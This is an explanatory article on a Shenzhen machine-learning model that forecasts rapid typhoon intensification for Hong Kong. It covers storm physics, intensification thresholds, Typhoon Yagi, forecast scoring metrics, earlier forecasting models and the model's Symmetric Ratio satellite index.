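# The Chinese AI model that forecasts rapid typhoon intensification for Hong Kong

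## Rapid intensification and how its forecasts are scored

In June 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that a machine-learning model from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT) was in place at the Hong Kong Observatory, the city's official weather service, and at mainland China's National Meteorological Centre. The model forecasts only whether a typhoon will strengthen very fast in the next 12 or 24 hours, which meteorologists call rapid intensification. The Star's reprint of the story, *Chinese AI improves forecasts as Hong Kong braces for super typhoons*, ranks this among the hardest things for meteorologists to forecast.

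### Storm structure and energy

A tropical cyclone is a rotating storm that forms over tropical or subtropical seas. Mainland China's national standard, *Grade of tropical cyclones* (Standardization Administration of China, 2006), limits the term to storms with no weather front and with organised convection, meaning thunderstorms that hold together in a pattern around the centre. Strong tropical cyclones are called typhoons in the western North Pacific and hurricanes in the Atlantic.

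A typhoon gets its energy from the sea. Chan's *Why do Tropical Cyclones Require Sea Surface Temperatures of 26°C to Form?* compares the storm to an engine fuelled by warm, moist air. As the air rises in tall clouds, it cools and its water vapour condenses into droplets, releasing latent heat. The sea generally has to be at least 26°C, because little or no deep cloud develops over cooler water. The warm layer also has to be about 50 metres deep, because the storm's winds stir up colder water from below, which would soon cool a thin layer.

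The heating that matters most for the wind happens in the inner core, which consists of the calm eye, the eyewall (the ring of thunderstorms around the eye, where the wind is strongest) and the thunderstorms close by, all within roughly 100 km of the centre. Heating there warms the air over the eye. Warm air is light, so the pressure at the surface drops and the winds around the eye speed up. *Recent global increase in multiple rapid intensification of tropical cyclones* (Manikanta, Joseph and Naidu, 2023) explains that heating strengthens the wind more efficiently when the core already spins fast, so a storm of middling strength tends to gain more in a day than a weak one. Surface friction also grows as the wind strengthens, and eventually cancels this advantage. In the storms of 1981 to 2020, the average 24-hour gain was largest at winds of 64 to 82 knots.

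Warm water, moist air at low levels and weak vertical wind shear favour rapid intensification. Shear is the difference between the wind near the surface and the wind high up, and strong shear tilts a storm and disrupts its core. Storms that strengthen at an ordinary pace depend on the same conditions. Manikanta and colleagues know of no process unique to rapid intensification, so favourable conditions alone do not show which storms will intensify rapidly.

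The fast ones are also most of the dangerous ones. Lee, Tippett and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid intensification and the bimodal distribution of tropical cyclone intensity*, sorted 3,069 storms from 1981 to 2012 by whether they had ever gained at least 35 knots within 24 hours. Of the 766 that had, 603 became major storms, with winds above 96 knots (49 m/s). Of the 2,303 that had not, only 141 did. By these counts 81% of major storms had been through a burst. (The paper's abstract gives 79%, but that is the share of fast-strengthening storms that became major.)

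A storm forecast has two main parts: the track, which is the path of the centre, and the intensity, which is the highest sustained wind near the centre. Track is easier to forecast because large weather systems steer the storm, and Huang, Mu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmark dataset and deep learning method for global tropical cyclone forecasting* that these systems are fairly stable and that models simulate them well. Intensity depends both on the surroundings and on processes inside the core, where good measurements are scarce and a coarse model grid smooths out the eyewall. A model that forecasts one well may therefore forecast the other poorly. The rapidly intensifying storms in Huang and colleagues' tests travelled in nearly straight lines, so the team's model forecast their tracks more accurately than those of storms in general. However, the official Chinese forecasts of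 these storms' intensity were markedly worse than usual.

### Thresholds and wind scales

The June 2026 story defines rapid intensification as a rise in a storm's maximum sustained wind of 15 m/s (29.2 knots) within 24 hours or 10 m/s (19.4 knots) within 12 hours. The 12-hour threshold requires a faster rise, and it includes storms that strengthen quickly but level off before 24 hours have passed.

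The US threshold for rapid intensification is a wind speed increase of 30 knots (15.4 m/s) in 24 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hurricane Rapid Intensification* (2024). American agencies record storm winds in steps of 5 knots, so thresholds of 15 m/s and 30 knots select the same cases in their data.

Rapid intensification has no definition that is accepted worldwide, according to Wong and Lui (2025) in *"Rapid Intensification" of Tropical Cyclones*, written for the Observatory's readers. An average storm takes about a day to grow from a tropical depression to near tropical storm strength, and another day to become a severe tropical storm. Wong and Lui say that anything faster may count as rapid. Their reference values are much lower than the Shenzhen or US ones, and lower still for the South China Sea, which is next to Hong Kong.

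| Threshold | Period | m/s | knots | km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen model | 24 h | 15 | 29.2 | 54 |
| Shenzhen model | 12 h | 10 | 19.4 | 36 |
| US | 24 h | 15.4 | 30 | 55.6 |
| Observatory, western North Pacific | 24 h | 12.5 | 24.3 | 45 |
| Observatory, South China Sea | 24 h | 11.1 | 21.6 | 40 |

Agencies also average sustained wind over different periods. The Observatory uses 10 minutes, mainland China 2 minutes and the US 1 minute. Wind comes in gusts and lulls, so the highest 1-minute average in a storm is higher than the highest 10-minute average. An American forecaster will therefore tend to report a higher wind speed for the same storm than the Observatory does. Similarly, a rise of 15 m/s in the 10-minute wind is a somewhat bigger event than the same rise in the 1-minute wind, even though both meet the same threshold.

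The Hong Kong Observatory's *Classification of Tropical Cyclones* and the mainland standard divide storms into the same six classes, with nearly the same boundaries but different averages:

| Class | Hong Kong, 10-minute mean (km/h) | Mainland, 2-minute mean (m/s) | Mainland, in km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical depression | 41–62 | 10.8–17.1 | 39–61 |
| Tropical storm | 63–87 | 17.2–24.4 | 62–88 |
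| Severe tropical storm | 88–117 | 24.5–32.6 | 89–117 |
| Typhoon | 118–149 | 32.7–41.4 | 118–149 |
| Severe typhoon | 150–184 | 41.5–50.9 | 150–183 |
| Super typhoon | 185 or above | 51.0 or above | 184 or above |

Mainland China and Hong Kong use almost the same wind speed as the threshold for a "super typhoon", but the mainland's shorter averaging period makes it a little easier to reach. A storm near the threshold can therefore be a super typhoon in a mainland bulletin and a severe typhoon in a Hong Kong one. The mainland added its top two classes in 2006. Hong Kong followed in 2009 to make people more vigilant when an intense typhoon approaches, according to the Hong Kong Observatory's *The New 3-tier Typhoon Classification*.

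### Typhoon Yagi, September 2024

Yagi formed east of the Philippines on 1 September 2024, passed over Luzon on 2 September and had reached the South China Sea by 3 September. At 5 a.m. that day, Hong Kong time, the Observatory put its winds at 75 km/h. At 5 a.m. on 4 September they were 110 km/h, a rise of 35 km/h that meets none of the thresholds above. At 5 a.m. on 5 September they were 205 km/h.

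That second day's gain of 95 km/h is 26 m/s, or 51 knots. If a forecaster on the morning of 4 September had assumed the storm would strengthen as much as it had the day before, the forecast for the next morning would have been about 145 km/h, an ordinary typhoon. The storm was actually a super typhoon by then, two classes higher.

Yagi intensified within a few hundred kilometres of land. According to the Hong Kong Observatory's *Report on Super Typhoon Yagi(2411)*, the storm was about 460 km southeast of the city at 6:40 p.m. on 4 September, partway through this intensification, when forecasters raised the No. 3 Strong Wind Signal. They raised the No. 8 Gale or Storm Signal at 6:20 p.m. on 5 September. Yagi came closest at around 8 p.m. that day, about 330 km south of the city and 15 hours after the 205 km/h reading. It peaked at 230 km/h in the early hours of 6 September and hit Hainan Island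 near Wenchang that evening, still a super typhoon.

Yagi did relatively little harm in Hong Kong, where nine people were injured and there were at least 581 reports of fallen trees. It killed four people in Hainan and at least 323 in Vietnam, which it reached on 7 September. Torrential rain caused floods and landslides in many parts of Vietnam, so even a perfect wind forecast would have covered only part of the danger.

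Rapid intensification near a coast leaves people little time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service notes that people need time to secure buildings, stock supplies, move ships and evacuate. They decide how much of this to do based on how strong the storm is forecast to be. If a storm strengthens by two classes far out at sea, they still have days to change their plans, but near a coast they may have only hours. The same report cites research that counted fewer than five rapidly intensifying storms a year within 400 km of a coast in the 1980s and about 15 a year by 2020.

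Zhan and Feng (2025) studied the causes and predictability of Yagi's "explosive" strengthening in *2024年超强台风“摩羯”进入南海后“爆发式”增强的原因及可预报性*. Using mainland wind data and a looser threshold, a gain of more than 8 m/s in 12 hours, they found three separate episodes. The first began on 3 September and lasted 24 hours. During it, the wind rose from 25 to 58 m/s, and the storm went from typhoon to super typhoon in 15 hours. The second episode brought Yagi to its peak of 68 m/s. The third came over the warm Gulf of Tonkin, after the storm had passed Hainan and weakened, and raised the wind from 52 back to 60 m/s. Yagi spent a total of 64 hours at super typhoon strength.

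In the first episode, a shift of a few tens of kilometres in Yagi's core was enough to turn slow strengthening into rapid intensification. The sea was at 30 to 31°C, and a steady monsoon flow from the southwest kept supplying moist air. But six hours before the burst, the storm was still tilted, with its centre at mid-height about 80 km from its centre at the surface. Then the two centres lined up. The ring of strongest wind shrank from a radius of about 100 km to about 60 km, the air in the eye warmed, the pressure fell and the wind strengthened rapidly.

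Zhan and Feng checked whether a numerical model, which computes the weather from the equations of physics, could have predicted the rapid intensification. They used a Shanghai forecast ensemble, a set of 20 runs of one such model that together show a range of outcomes. For the first 12 hours of the first episode, 40% of the runs started 48 hours ahead predicted the rapid intensification, compared with 35% of those started 24 hours ahead and 25% of those started 12 hours ahead. Forecasts normally improve as an event approaches, but these got worse. Zhan and Feng attribute this to the earliest runs starting from a weak storm, which the model could represent accurately and then had time to develop. For the full 24 hours, 20% of the runs started 48 hours ahead predicted the rapid intensification, and none of the later runs did. No run at any lead time predicted the second episode, and in the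 third nearly all of them kept the storm steady or weakened it.

### Scoring a forecast of a rare event

Rapid intensification is uncommon, so a forecaster can be right most of the time without ever predicting it. Huang and colleagues' test set for the western North Pacific, from 2017 to 2021, holds 2,602 cases, of which 192 (7.4%) were rapidly intensifying. A forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right in the other 2,410 cases (93%) but would have missed all 192 that were rapidly intensifying.

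The 7.4% includes some jumps that were partly or wholly over when the forecast began. Huang and colleagues counted a case if the storm gained 15.4 m/s over any 24-hour stretch between 24 hours before the forecast and 24 hours after it. If they had counted only jumps in the coming 24 hours, the share would be lower and always forecasting "never" would look even better.

The percentage of correct forecasts can hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* works through an example from 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the United States issued 2,803 yes-or-no tornado forecasts. He was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley's real achievement was predicting 28 of the 51 tornadoes, though he also issued 72 false alarms.

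The way out is to leave the easy cases out of the sum. Each yes-or-no forecast ends up as a hit (forecast yes, and it happened), a miss (forecast no, and it happened), a false alarm (forecast yes, and it did not happen) or a correct "no". Three scores use only the first three counts:

- Probability of detection: POD = hits / (hits + misses). The share of actual events that the forecasts caught.
- False alarm ratio: FAR = false alarms / (hits + false alarms). The share of "yes" forecasts that did not come true.
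- Critical success index: CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

Better forecasts have a higher POD and CSI and a lower FAR. Machine-learning papers often call POD "recall", and their "precision" is 1 − FAR.

Take an invented set of 1,000 forecasts with 75 rapid intensification events, close to the real base rate. A model says "yes" 100 times and is right 45 times. That gives 45 hits, 55 false alarms, 30 misses and 870 correct "no" forecasts. POD is 45/75, or 60%. FAR is 55/100, or 55%. CSI is 45/130, or 35%. Here is how the model compares with three lazier strategies on the same invented cases:

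| Strategy | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | POD | FAR | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 45 | 30 | 55 | 91.5% | 60% | 55% | 35% |
| Always "no" | 0 | 75 | 0 | 92.5% | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| "Yes" only in the 10 surest cases | 9 | 66 | 1 | 93.3% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| Always "yes" | 75 | 0 | 925 | 7.5% | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5% |

The model has lower accuracy than always forecasting "no". A forecaster who predicts rapid intensification only when nearly certain gets an excellent false alarm ratio (FAR) but misses 66 of 75 events. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* therefore advises reading FAR together with the probability of detection (POD). POD is also inadequate alone, since always forecasting "yes" gets a perfect score. The critical success index (CSI) is harder to inflate because both misses and false alarms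 lower it. However, it weights them equally, while a city deciding whether to evacuate may consider one worse than the other.

The three scores are tied together by a little algebra. Dividing hits + misses + false alarms by hits gives

1/CSI = 1/POD + 1/(1 − FAR) − 1

and for the invented model 1/0.60 + 1/0.45 − 1 = 2.89, which is 1/0.346. Anyone who has two of the scores for the same set of forecasts can work out the third, which is handy for checking published numbers.

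The false alarm *ratio* is easy to confuse with the false alarm *rate*. The ratio is the number of false alarms divided by all the "yes" forecasts, while the rate is the same number divided by all the occasions when the event did not happen. For the invented model, the ratio is 55/100, or 55%, and the rate is 55/925, or 5.9%. When events are rare, the rate is nearly always small, which makes the forecasts look better than they are.

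Specialists also confuse the two terms. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), which corrected an earlier paper that had used the wrong term, surveyed articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals from 2001 to 2007. Of the 26 that used either term, 10 used it inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The Star quotes SIAT as saying that the Shenzhen model had "a lower false alarm rate" than US forecasters, but that phrase alone doesn't show which of the two measures was lower.

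## Forecasting rapid intensification before the Shenzhen model

### Numerical models

A numerical model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. It starts from an estimate of the current weather, uses the equations of physics to calculate how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each box change over a short time step, and repeats this until the forecast time. Each box has one value for each quantity, so the model can't represent anything smaller than a few boxes. With boxes 25 km wide, only two or three would fit between the middle of Yagi's eye and its ring of strongest wind, 60 km out, which is too few to represent a sharp peak in the wind.

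Thunderstorms are smaller still, so a coarse model replaces them with a parameterisation, a simplified formula that uses the average conditions in a grid box to estimate how much heat its thunderstorms release. The formula can get the total roughly right but put the heat in the wrong place. This is a serious error in a typhoon, because heating outside the inner core strengthens the wind much less than heating inside it.

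In *Operational Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification at the National Hurricane Center*, DeMaria and colleagues (2021) compared three decades of American forecasts with what the storms did. They count a model as useful if it predicts at least some rapid intensification and no more than half of its alarms are false. By this standard, no model that forecast wind speed directly was useful between 1991 and about 2015. In the early 1990s the US hurricane model GFDL predicted about 20% of Atlantic events (a 30-knot rise in wind speed in 24 hours), but about 90% of its alarms were false. GFDL had a fairly coarse grid, simplified thunderstorms and no ocean model to cool the sea under the storm. The US global model, GFS, predicted no Atlantic events until 2016–2020, and then only 1%. HWRF, a newer hurricane model with a finer grid around the storm, predicted about 10% in those years,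 and 40 to 50% of its alarms were false.

Models that cover the seas off China showed the same weakness with Typhoon Lekima in 2019. In *Research on the Forecasting Capability of CMA-TRAMS Model for Rapid Intensification*, Huang Yanyan, Chen Zitong and colleagues (2024) examined operational forecasts of the typhoon from CMA-TRAMS, the China Meteorological Administration's model for the South China Sea, and HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Both models forecast that Lekima would strengthen, but much more slowly than it did. Neither forecast met the 24-hour or 12-hour standard for rapid intensification, though both met a 6-hour one.

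The team then reran CMA-TRAMS with different settings. Shrinking the grid boxes from 9 km to 3 km improved the track and the general course of the intensity, but did not improve the forecast of rapid intensification. Placing a 3 km grid inside a 9 km one helped a lot, as did combining a new treatment of sea temperature with starting data that had more vertical levels. That combination widened the temperature difference between sea and air, so more heat flowed into the storm, the core became warmer and moister, and the pressure fell faster. However, the team tested these settings only on Lekima, whose outcome it already knew, and they might make other storms strengthen too fast.

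Regional models had improved considerably by then. *The Performance of Operational Regional Dynamical Model Forecasts* (Moskaitis, Doyle and Stern, 2024) reports that these models now forecast rapid intensification nearly as often as it happens, and that they were consistently accurate for Hurricane Idalia in 2023. It also cites Hurricane Otis, from the same year, as a stark reminder of the deficiencies that remain. *A Forecast Cycle–Based Evaluation for Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification Forecasts*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, notes that researchers still don't fully understand what triggers rapid intensification, so faster computers alone would not be enough.

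### Statistical-dynamical models

Another approach is to leave the core out and ask how past storms behaved in similar surroundings. The best-known example is SHIPS, the Statistical Hurricane Intensity Prediction Scheme, which the US National Hurricane Center has run since 1991. DeMaria, Mainelli and colleagues (2005), in *Further Improvements to the Statistical Hurricane Intensity Prediction Scheme (SHIPS)*, describe the 2003 version, which works like this:

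1. Take the Atlantic storms of 1989 to 2002 while they were over water, and look up in the best track how much their wind changed over the next 12 hours, 24 hours and so on.
2. For each case, calculate 16 predictors from the weather that actually occurred along the storm's path.
3. For each forecast period, fit a linear formula: change in wind = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₆x₁₆, where the x's are the predictors and the b's are the weights that fit the past cases best.
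4. For a new storm, calculate the same predictors from the current observations and a global model's forecast along the expected track. The formula then gives one number for each period, the expected change in knots.
5. If the track crosses land, reduce the wind by 10% at landfall and let it decay from there.

The predictors fall into a few groups:

| Group | Predictors in the 2003 version |
|---|---|
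| The storm now | Maximum wind; its change over the past 12 hours; the product of the two; east–west speed of travel; level of the winds that steer it; time of season |
| Room to grow | Gap between the current wind and the highest wind the sea temperature could support; the square of that gap |
| Wind shear | Shear; shear adjusted for latitude; shear multiplied by the storm's current wind |
| Surrounding air | Temperature, humidity, rotation, outflow at high levels, and stability |

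SHIPS has little information about the inner core, partly by design. The global model often puts the storm in a slightly different place from the official forecast, and the storm's own winds would then distort the calculated wind shear. The developers therefore averaged most of the atmospheric predictors over a ring from 200 to 800 km from the centre, which excludes the whole inner core.

A linear formula also adds the effect of each predictor separately, so an extra knot of shear lowers the forecast equally for weak and strong storms, although they respond differently. The SHIPS developers addressed this in 2002 by adding the product of shear and current wind as a separate predictor. They would have to think of every other such combination and add it by hand.

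Averaging is a bigger problem for rare events. Suppose that under certain conditions one storm in five gains 40 knots in a day and the other four gain 10 knots. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average, 16 knots, for all five. This is a sensible forecast of intensity, but it never reaches the 30 knots that count as rapid intensification. SHIPS behaved much like this. From 2001 to 2003 its average 24-hour error in the Atlantic was 9.3 knots, against 12.0 for a simpler formula that used only the storm's recent behaviour and the climate record. Yet even in 2016–2020 it correctly forecast only about 3% of the Atlantic's rapid intensification events. In the eastern North Pacific, where such events are more common, it correctly forecast nearly 20%.

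Satellite images could supply some of the missing information about a storm's core. In an experimental version, DeMaria's team fitted a second regression to the errors remaining from the first. It used the share of the area 50 to 200 km from the centre with cloud tops colder than −20°C, and how uneven cloud-top temperatures were around the storm. (The Shenzhen team's Symmetric Ratio measures something similar.) In the Atlantic, the regression also used the heat stored in the upper ocean. The satellite data reduced errors by up to 7% in the eastern Pacific and up to 3.5% in the western part of the Atlantic.

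### From wind speeds to probabilities

In 2001 the National Hurricane Center got the SHIPS Rapid Intensification Index, which estimates the probability that a storm will intensify rapidly in the next 24 hours. The original version scored each predictor between 0 and 1 by how much it favoured rapid intensification. For instance, wind shear of 30 knots scored 0 and shear of 2 knots scored 1. The developers then looked up how often past storms with similar scores had intensified rapidly. The later version in Kaplan, DeMaria and Knaff's *A Revised Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification Index* uses linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of predictors that best separates the rapid cases from the rest.

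A probability needs a different score from a yes-or-no forecast. The Brier score is the average of (F − O)², where F is the forecast probability and O is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier skill score compares this with the score of a forecaster who always gives the long-term average frequency:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / Brier score of the constant forecast)

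A skill score of 0 means a forecast is no better than the constant forecast, and 1 means it is perfect. The index had modest skill in the Atlantic, where it rarely gave a probability above 50%, and more in the eastern Pacific. DTOPS, a tool introduced in 2018, feeds the wind forecasts of several models into a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. In 2018–2020 it scored best at four of eight thresholds in the Atlantic and six of eight in the eastern Pacific. The models' wind forecasts evidently contained useful information about rapid intensification, even when none of them reached the threshold.

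Human forecasters also rarely predicted rapid intensification. In the late 1980s, before SHIPS and GFDL existed, the National Hurricane Center's official Atlantic forecasts included it about 20% as often as it occurred. After the new models arrived, the figure fell below 10% and stayed there until 2000. The drop is understandable, since SHIPS almost never forecast rapid intensification and GFDL was nearly always wrong when it did, though DeMaria and colleagues add that an earlier deadline may have contributed. In 2016–2020, the official forecasts predicted at most 14% of events in the Atlantic and 35% in the eastern Pacific, depending on the threshold.

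In the western North Pacific, the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center used a regional version of SHIPS, a linear regression that Knaff, Sampson and DeMaria describe in *An Operational Statistical Typhoon Intensity Prediction Scheme for the Western North Pacific*. The centre also averaged the intensity forecasts of several models. These averages had some of the lowest errors overall, but *Deterministic Rapid Intensity Forecast Guidance* (2023) notes that they were generally too low during rapid intensification. *A Rapid Intensification Deterministic Ensemble (RIDE)* (2023) describes a method that combines seven models by logistic regression to correct for this. In a year of independent tests, the method gave few false alarms but still forecast too few cases of rapid intensification.

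### Li Qinglan's regression scheme and the sea-land ratio

Li Qinglan's team at SIAT started with the same kind of formula as SHIPS. SHIPS is fitted without storms that cross major land areas and corrects for land afterwards. This suits southern China poorly, because the most important forecasts there are for storms close to the coast. In *Statistical Models for Tropical Cyclone Intensity Forecasting Based on Meteorological Big Data* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2016), the team included land as a predictor in the regression. The formula forecast intensity 12 to 48 hours ahead, with average errors of 2.16 m/s at 12 hours and 3.93 m/s at 24 hours.

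Two years later, Li Qinglan and colleagues (2018) published a fuller version in *Statistical Regression Scheme for Intensity Prediction of Tropical Cyclones*. They used storms from 2000 to 2015, with best tracks from both the Shanghai Typhoon Institute and the Joint Typhoon Warning Center. They fitted the formula on 2000–2011 and tested it on 2012–2015, forecasting at 12-hour intervals from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Most of the 26 candidate predictors were familiar from SHIPS, including the averages over the 200–800 km ring, but the sea-land ratio was new.

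To compute it, draw a circle with a radius of 500 km around the storm's centre:

sea-land ratio = area of sea in the circle / total area of the circle

The index must be the sea's share of the circle. The 2018 abstract describes it as the ratio of seawater area to land area, but that ratio would have no upper limit, and the team's cut-offs all lie between 0 and 1. The team classed a storm as over the open ocean if the index was above 0.99, near the coast if it was between 0.5 and 0.99, and over land if it was below 0.5. On a straight coast, the index would be 0.5 for a storm centred on the shoreline and about 0.8 for one 250 km offshore. A storm approaching that coast from the sea would enter the near-coast class about 470 km out.

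The ratio improved forecasts near the coast and over land compared with the same kind of formula without it. The gain was moderate, according to *李晴岚研究员团队在西北太平洋热带气旋强度预报研究取得进展* (2019), a notice in SIAT's own Journal of Integration Technology. Over the open ocean and near the coast, the strongest predictors were still the familiar ones: the wind change over the past 12 hours, how much more the storm could strengthen, and wind shear.

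In *Tropical Cyclones Intensity Prediction in the Western North Pacific* (2022), Zhu, Li and colleagues kept their 26 predictors but replaced the formula with boosted regression trees. A decision tree splits cases by a series of questions, such as whether the sea is warmer than a certain temperature and then whether the shear is below a certain value. The effect of one predictor can therefore depend on another without anyone specifying this in advance. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. With the same training and test years as in the 2018 study, the average error fell by 26% on the Shanghai data and by 11% on the American data. Near the coast, the sea-land ratio was again important, while shear mattered little.

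Zhu and colleagues also ran the trees on typhoons Soudelor (2015) and Mangkhut (2018). Although the trees had greatly reduced the average error and their forecasts followed the general rise and fall of the wind, the team judged the forecasts "not satisfactory" during rapid intensification. Like SHIPS, the trees forecast a wind change, and they had learned mostly from ordinary cases.

### Machine learning for rapid intensification

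Other groups trained models to predict directly whether a storm would rapidly intensify. In *Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification Probabilistic Forecasts*, Mercer and Grimes (2017) built a voting ensemble of 41 classifiers: 18 neural networks, 18 random forests (collections of decision trees) and five support vector machines, which fit a boundary between two groups of cases. They began with 9,746 possible inputs, mostly values at single grid points around the storm, and used statistical tests to cut these to 17. Only six of the 17 were grid-point values, all east–west winds at high altitude.

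Mercer and Grimes had only 658 cases, 52 of which were rapid intensification. They trained the ensemble on a random 80% of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median Brier skill score was about 0.10, slightly below the existing SHIPS index's 0.13. They emphasize the upper end of the range, 0.38, but each test contained only about ten rapid cases, so some tests were bound to score high by chance. Cases from the same storm could also be in both the training and the test data, which makes a test easier than a real forecast.

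Under simple majority voting, the ensemble's 41 members forecast rapid intensification only about 62% as often as it happened. Lowering the threshold to 35% of the votes produced more alarms, many of them false. Mercer, Grimes and Wood (2019) acknowledge in *An Updated Machine Learning Ensemble for Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification Forecasting* that the 2017 hurricane season then revealed "important limitations" in the ensemble.

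NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, had more success with inputs from the storm's core. *The Development of a Consensus Machine Learning Model* (2023) combines six standard algorithms that classify storms as weakening, steady, intensifying or rapidly intensifying. Their input comes from the hurricane model HWRF, whose finer grid gives at least an estimate of conditions near the centre. Humidity in the inner core was especially useful. The developers also rebalanced the training data by adding realistic artificial cases of rapid intensification and removing ordinary cases that looked very similar to rapid ones. This raised the probability of detection by about 10%.

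*The Development of a Consensus Machine Learning Model* reports a POD of 56% for its model, against 10 to 30% for the operational models, and a FAR of 46%, against 50 to 60%. The formula linking the three scores gives a CSI of about 38% for the new model and between 9% and 23% for the others. NOAA's *Paper on using machine learning to improve rapid intensification forecasts* reports a smaller advantage. It rates the new model above most of the National Hurricane Center's guidance, in a comparison that includes the centre's official forecasts, but about level with SHIPS. That is hard to reconcile with the first paper's POD of at most 30% for every operational model. Ko and Alaka (2024) have since retrained the model on data from HAFS, NOAA's newer hurricane model.

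In mainland China, the National Meteorological Center developed its own model for the western North Pacific. *Forecast Model of Northwest Pacific Typhoon Rapid Intensification Based on XGBoost* (Qu Hongyu, Dong Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which uses XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, to forecast rapid intensification over the next 24 hours. The team trained it on data from 2015–2020 and tested it on data from 2021–2022. The most influential predictor was the storm's "fullness", which describes how far its strong winds spread outward from the ring of maximum wind, relative to the storm's size.

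Their tests show how much a model can lose when it leaves the laboratory. A model trained on analyses, which are after-the-fact estimates of the actual weather, did worse when it had to work from weather forecasts. Training a second version on forecasts recovered part of the loss, because it could learn to allow for their typical errors. The last column below follows from the published POD and CSI:

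| Training data | Test data | POD | False alarm rate | CSI | Implied false alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses | Analyses | 75% | 24% | 32% | 64% |
| Analyses | Forecasts | 68% | 26% | 27% | 69% |
| Forecasts | Forecasts | 72% | 25% | 30% | 66% |

The abstract's false alarm figures of 24 to 26% fit the other scores only if they are the share of cases without rapid intensification that were wrongly flagged, not the share of alarms that were false. About two in three alarms were false. The scores also imply that roughly 15% of the test cases were rapid intensification, about twice the share in Huang and colleagues' test set. If rapid intensification were as rare as in that set, about four in five alarms would be false at the same detection and false alarm rates.

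In January 2025 the Institute of Oceanology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a model based on contrastive learning, which trains a network to judge whether two cases are alike. According to the academy's *Scientists Develop New AI Method to Forecast Cyclone Rapid Intensification* (2025), the network takes satellite images and data on the air and sea for two storms, one known to have intensified rapidly and one to be forecast. It reduces each storm's data to a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists. The model compares the new storm with ten known cases in this way and forecasts rapid intensification if the distance is short for more than five of them. Pairing cases also eases the shortage of examples, since each rare case can be used in many comparisons.

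The model had an accuracy of 92.3% and "false alarms" of 8.9% on storms from 2020 and 2021 in the northwest Pacific. Accuracy was similar when the researchers replaced the after-the-fact data with ECMWF forecasts, which is closer to real use. The threshold for rapid intensification was 13 m/s in 24 hours, slightly lower than the Shenzhen model's 15 m/s.

How good this is depends on what the percentages mean. The announcement says that only 5% of tropical cyclones intensify rapidly, but this presumably refers to forecast periods, since a quarter of the storms in Lee and colleagues' count had a burst of at least 35 knots. If 5% of the test periods had rapid intensification, a forecast that always answered "no" would be 95% accurate. If 8.9% is a false alarm ratio, about one alarm in eleven was wrong, which is far better than any other model here. If it is a false alarm rate, 1,000 periods with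 50 rapid cases would produce about 85 false alarms and at most 50 hits.

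## How the Shenzhen model works

The Shenzhen model describes a storm as a list of numbers, gives the list to four classifiers and counts how many predict rapid intensification. *Influence of inner-core symmetry on tropical cyclone rapid intensification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the model and its most distinctive input, the Symmetric Ratio. Li Qinglan's team calculates this index from satellite images of the inner core, which SHIPS mostly left out.

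### The Symmetric Ratio

The team set out the calculation in a US patent application, *Tropical Cyclone Symmetry Structure Analysis Method and Apparatus, Device, and Storage Medium* (2025):

1. Take the storm's position and wind from a best track, which has an entry every six hours, and interpolate in a straight line to get hourly values.
2. Take the hourly image from a Fengyun-2 satellite, one of a series of Chinese weather satellites, at infrared wavelengths of 10.3 to 11.3 micrometres. The infrared signal gives the temperature of the cloud tops. High tops are cold, so low temperatures mark vigorous thunderstorms.
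3. Centre a polar grid on the storm, with points every 4 km outward and every 5° around, and interpolate the temperatures onto it.
4. Keep only the points between 50 and 100 km from the centre, about 900 in all. This leaves out the eye, where sinking air keeps the satellite reading warm even in a well-organised storm.
5. Find the 10th percentile of the temperatures (a tenth of the points are colder) and the 90th (a tenth are warmer), and calculate

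Symmetric Ratio = 1 − (90th percentile − 10th percentile) / 105

The 105 is the maximum spread, in degrees. The team set it for western North Pacific storms of 2009 to 2021, so other seas might need a different value.

If the 10th percentile is −75°C and the 90th is −54°C, the spread is 21 degrees and the index is 1 − 21/105 = 0.8. With a 90th percentile of −12°C, the spread is 63 degrees and the index falls to 0.4. Using percentiles rather than the coldest and warmest points prevents a few odd readings from having a large effect on the index.

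Percentiles also ignore where in the ring the cold cloud lies. Here are five invented rings:

| What the satellite sees between 50 and 100 km | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold cloud everywhere | −70°C | −70°C | 1.0 |
| Cold cloud with a gap 30° wide | −70°C | −70°C | 1.0 |
| Cold cloud with a gap 108° wide | −70°C | −10°C | 0.43 |
| Cold cloud out to 85 km in every direction, low cloud beyond | −70°C | −10°C | 0.43 |
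| No cloud at all, only warm sea | 20°C | 20°C | 1.0 |

The storm in the fourth row is perfectly round, yet it scores the same as the one in the third row, which is missing nearly a third of its ring. The small gap in the second row doesn't affect the score because it covers less than a tenth of the points. The index therefore measures evenness rather than strict symmetry, which means that a storm looks the same in every direction. Measuring symmetry would require comparing points at the same distance from the centre. Badly lopsided storms usually score low, but a storm can score low without being lopsided.

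The index does not measure how cold the cloud is, so a ring without any thunderstorms can score as high as a complete eyewall, as the last row shows. The classifiers would need some other input to tell the two apart.

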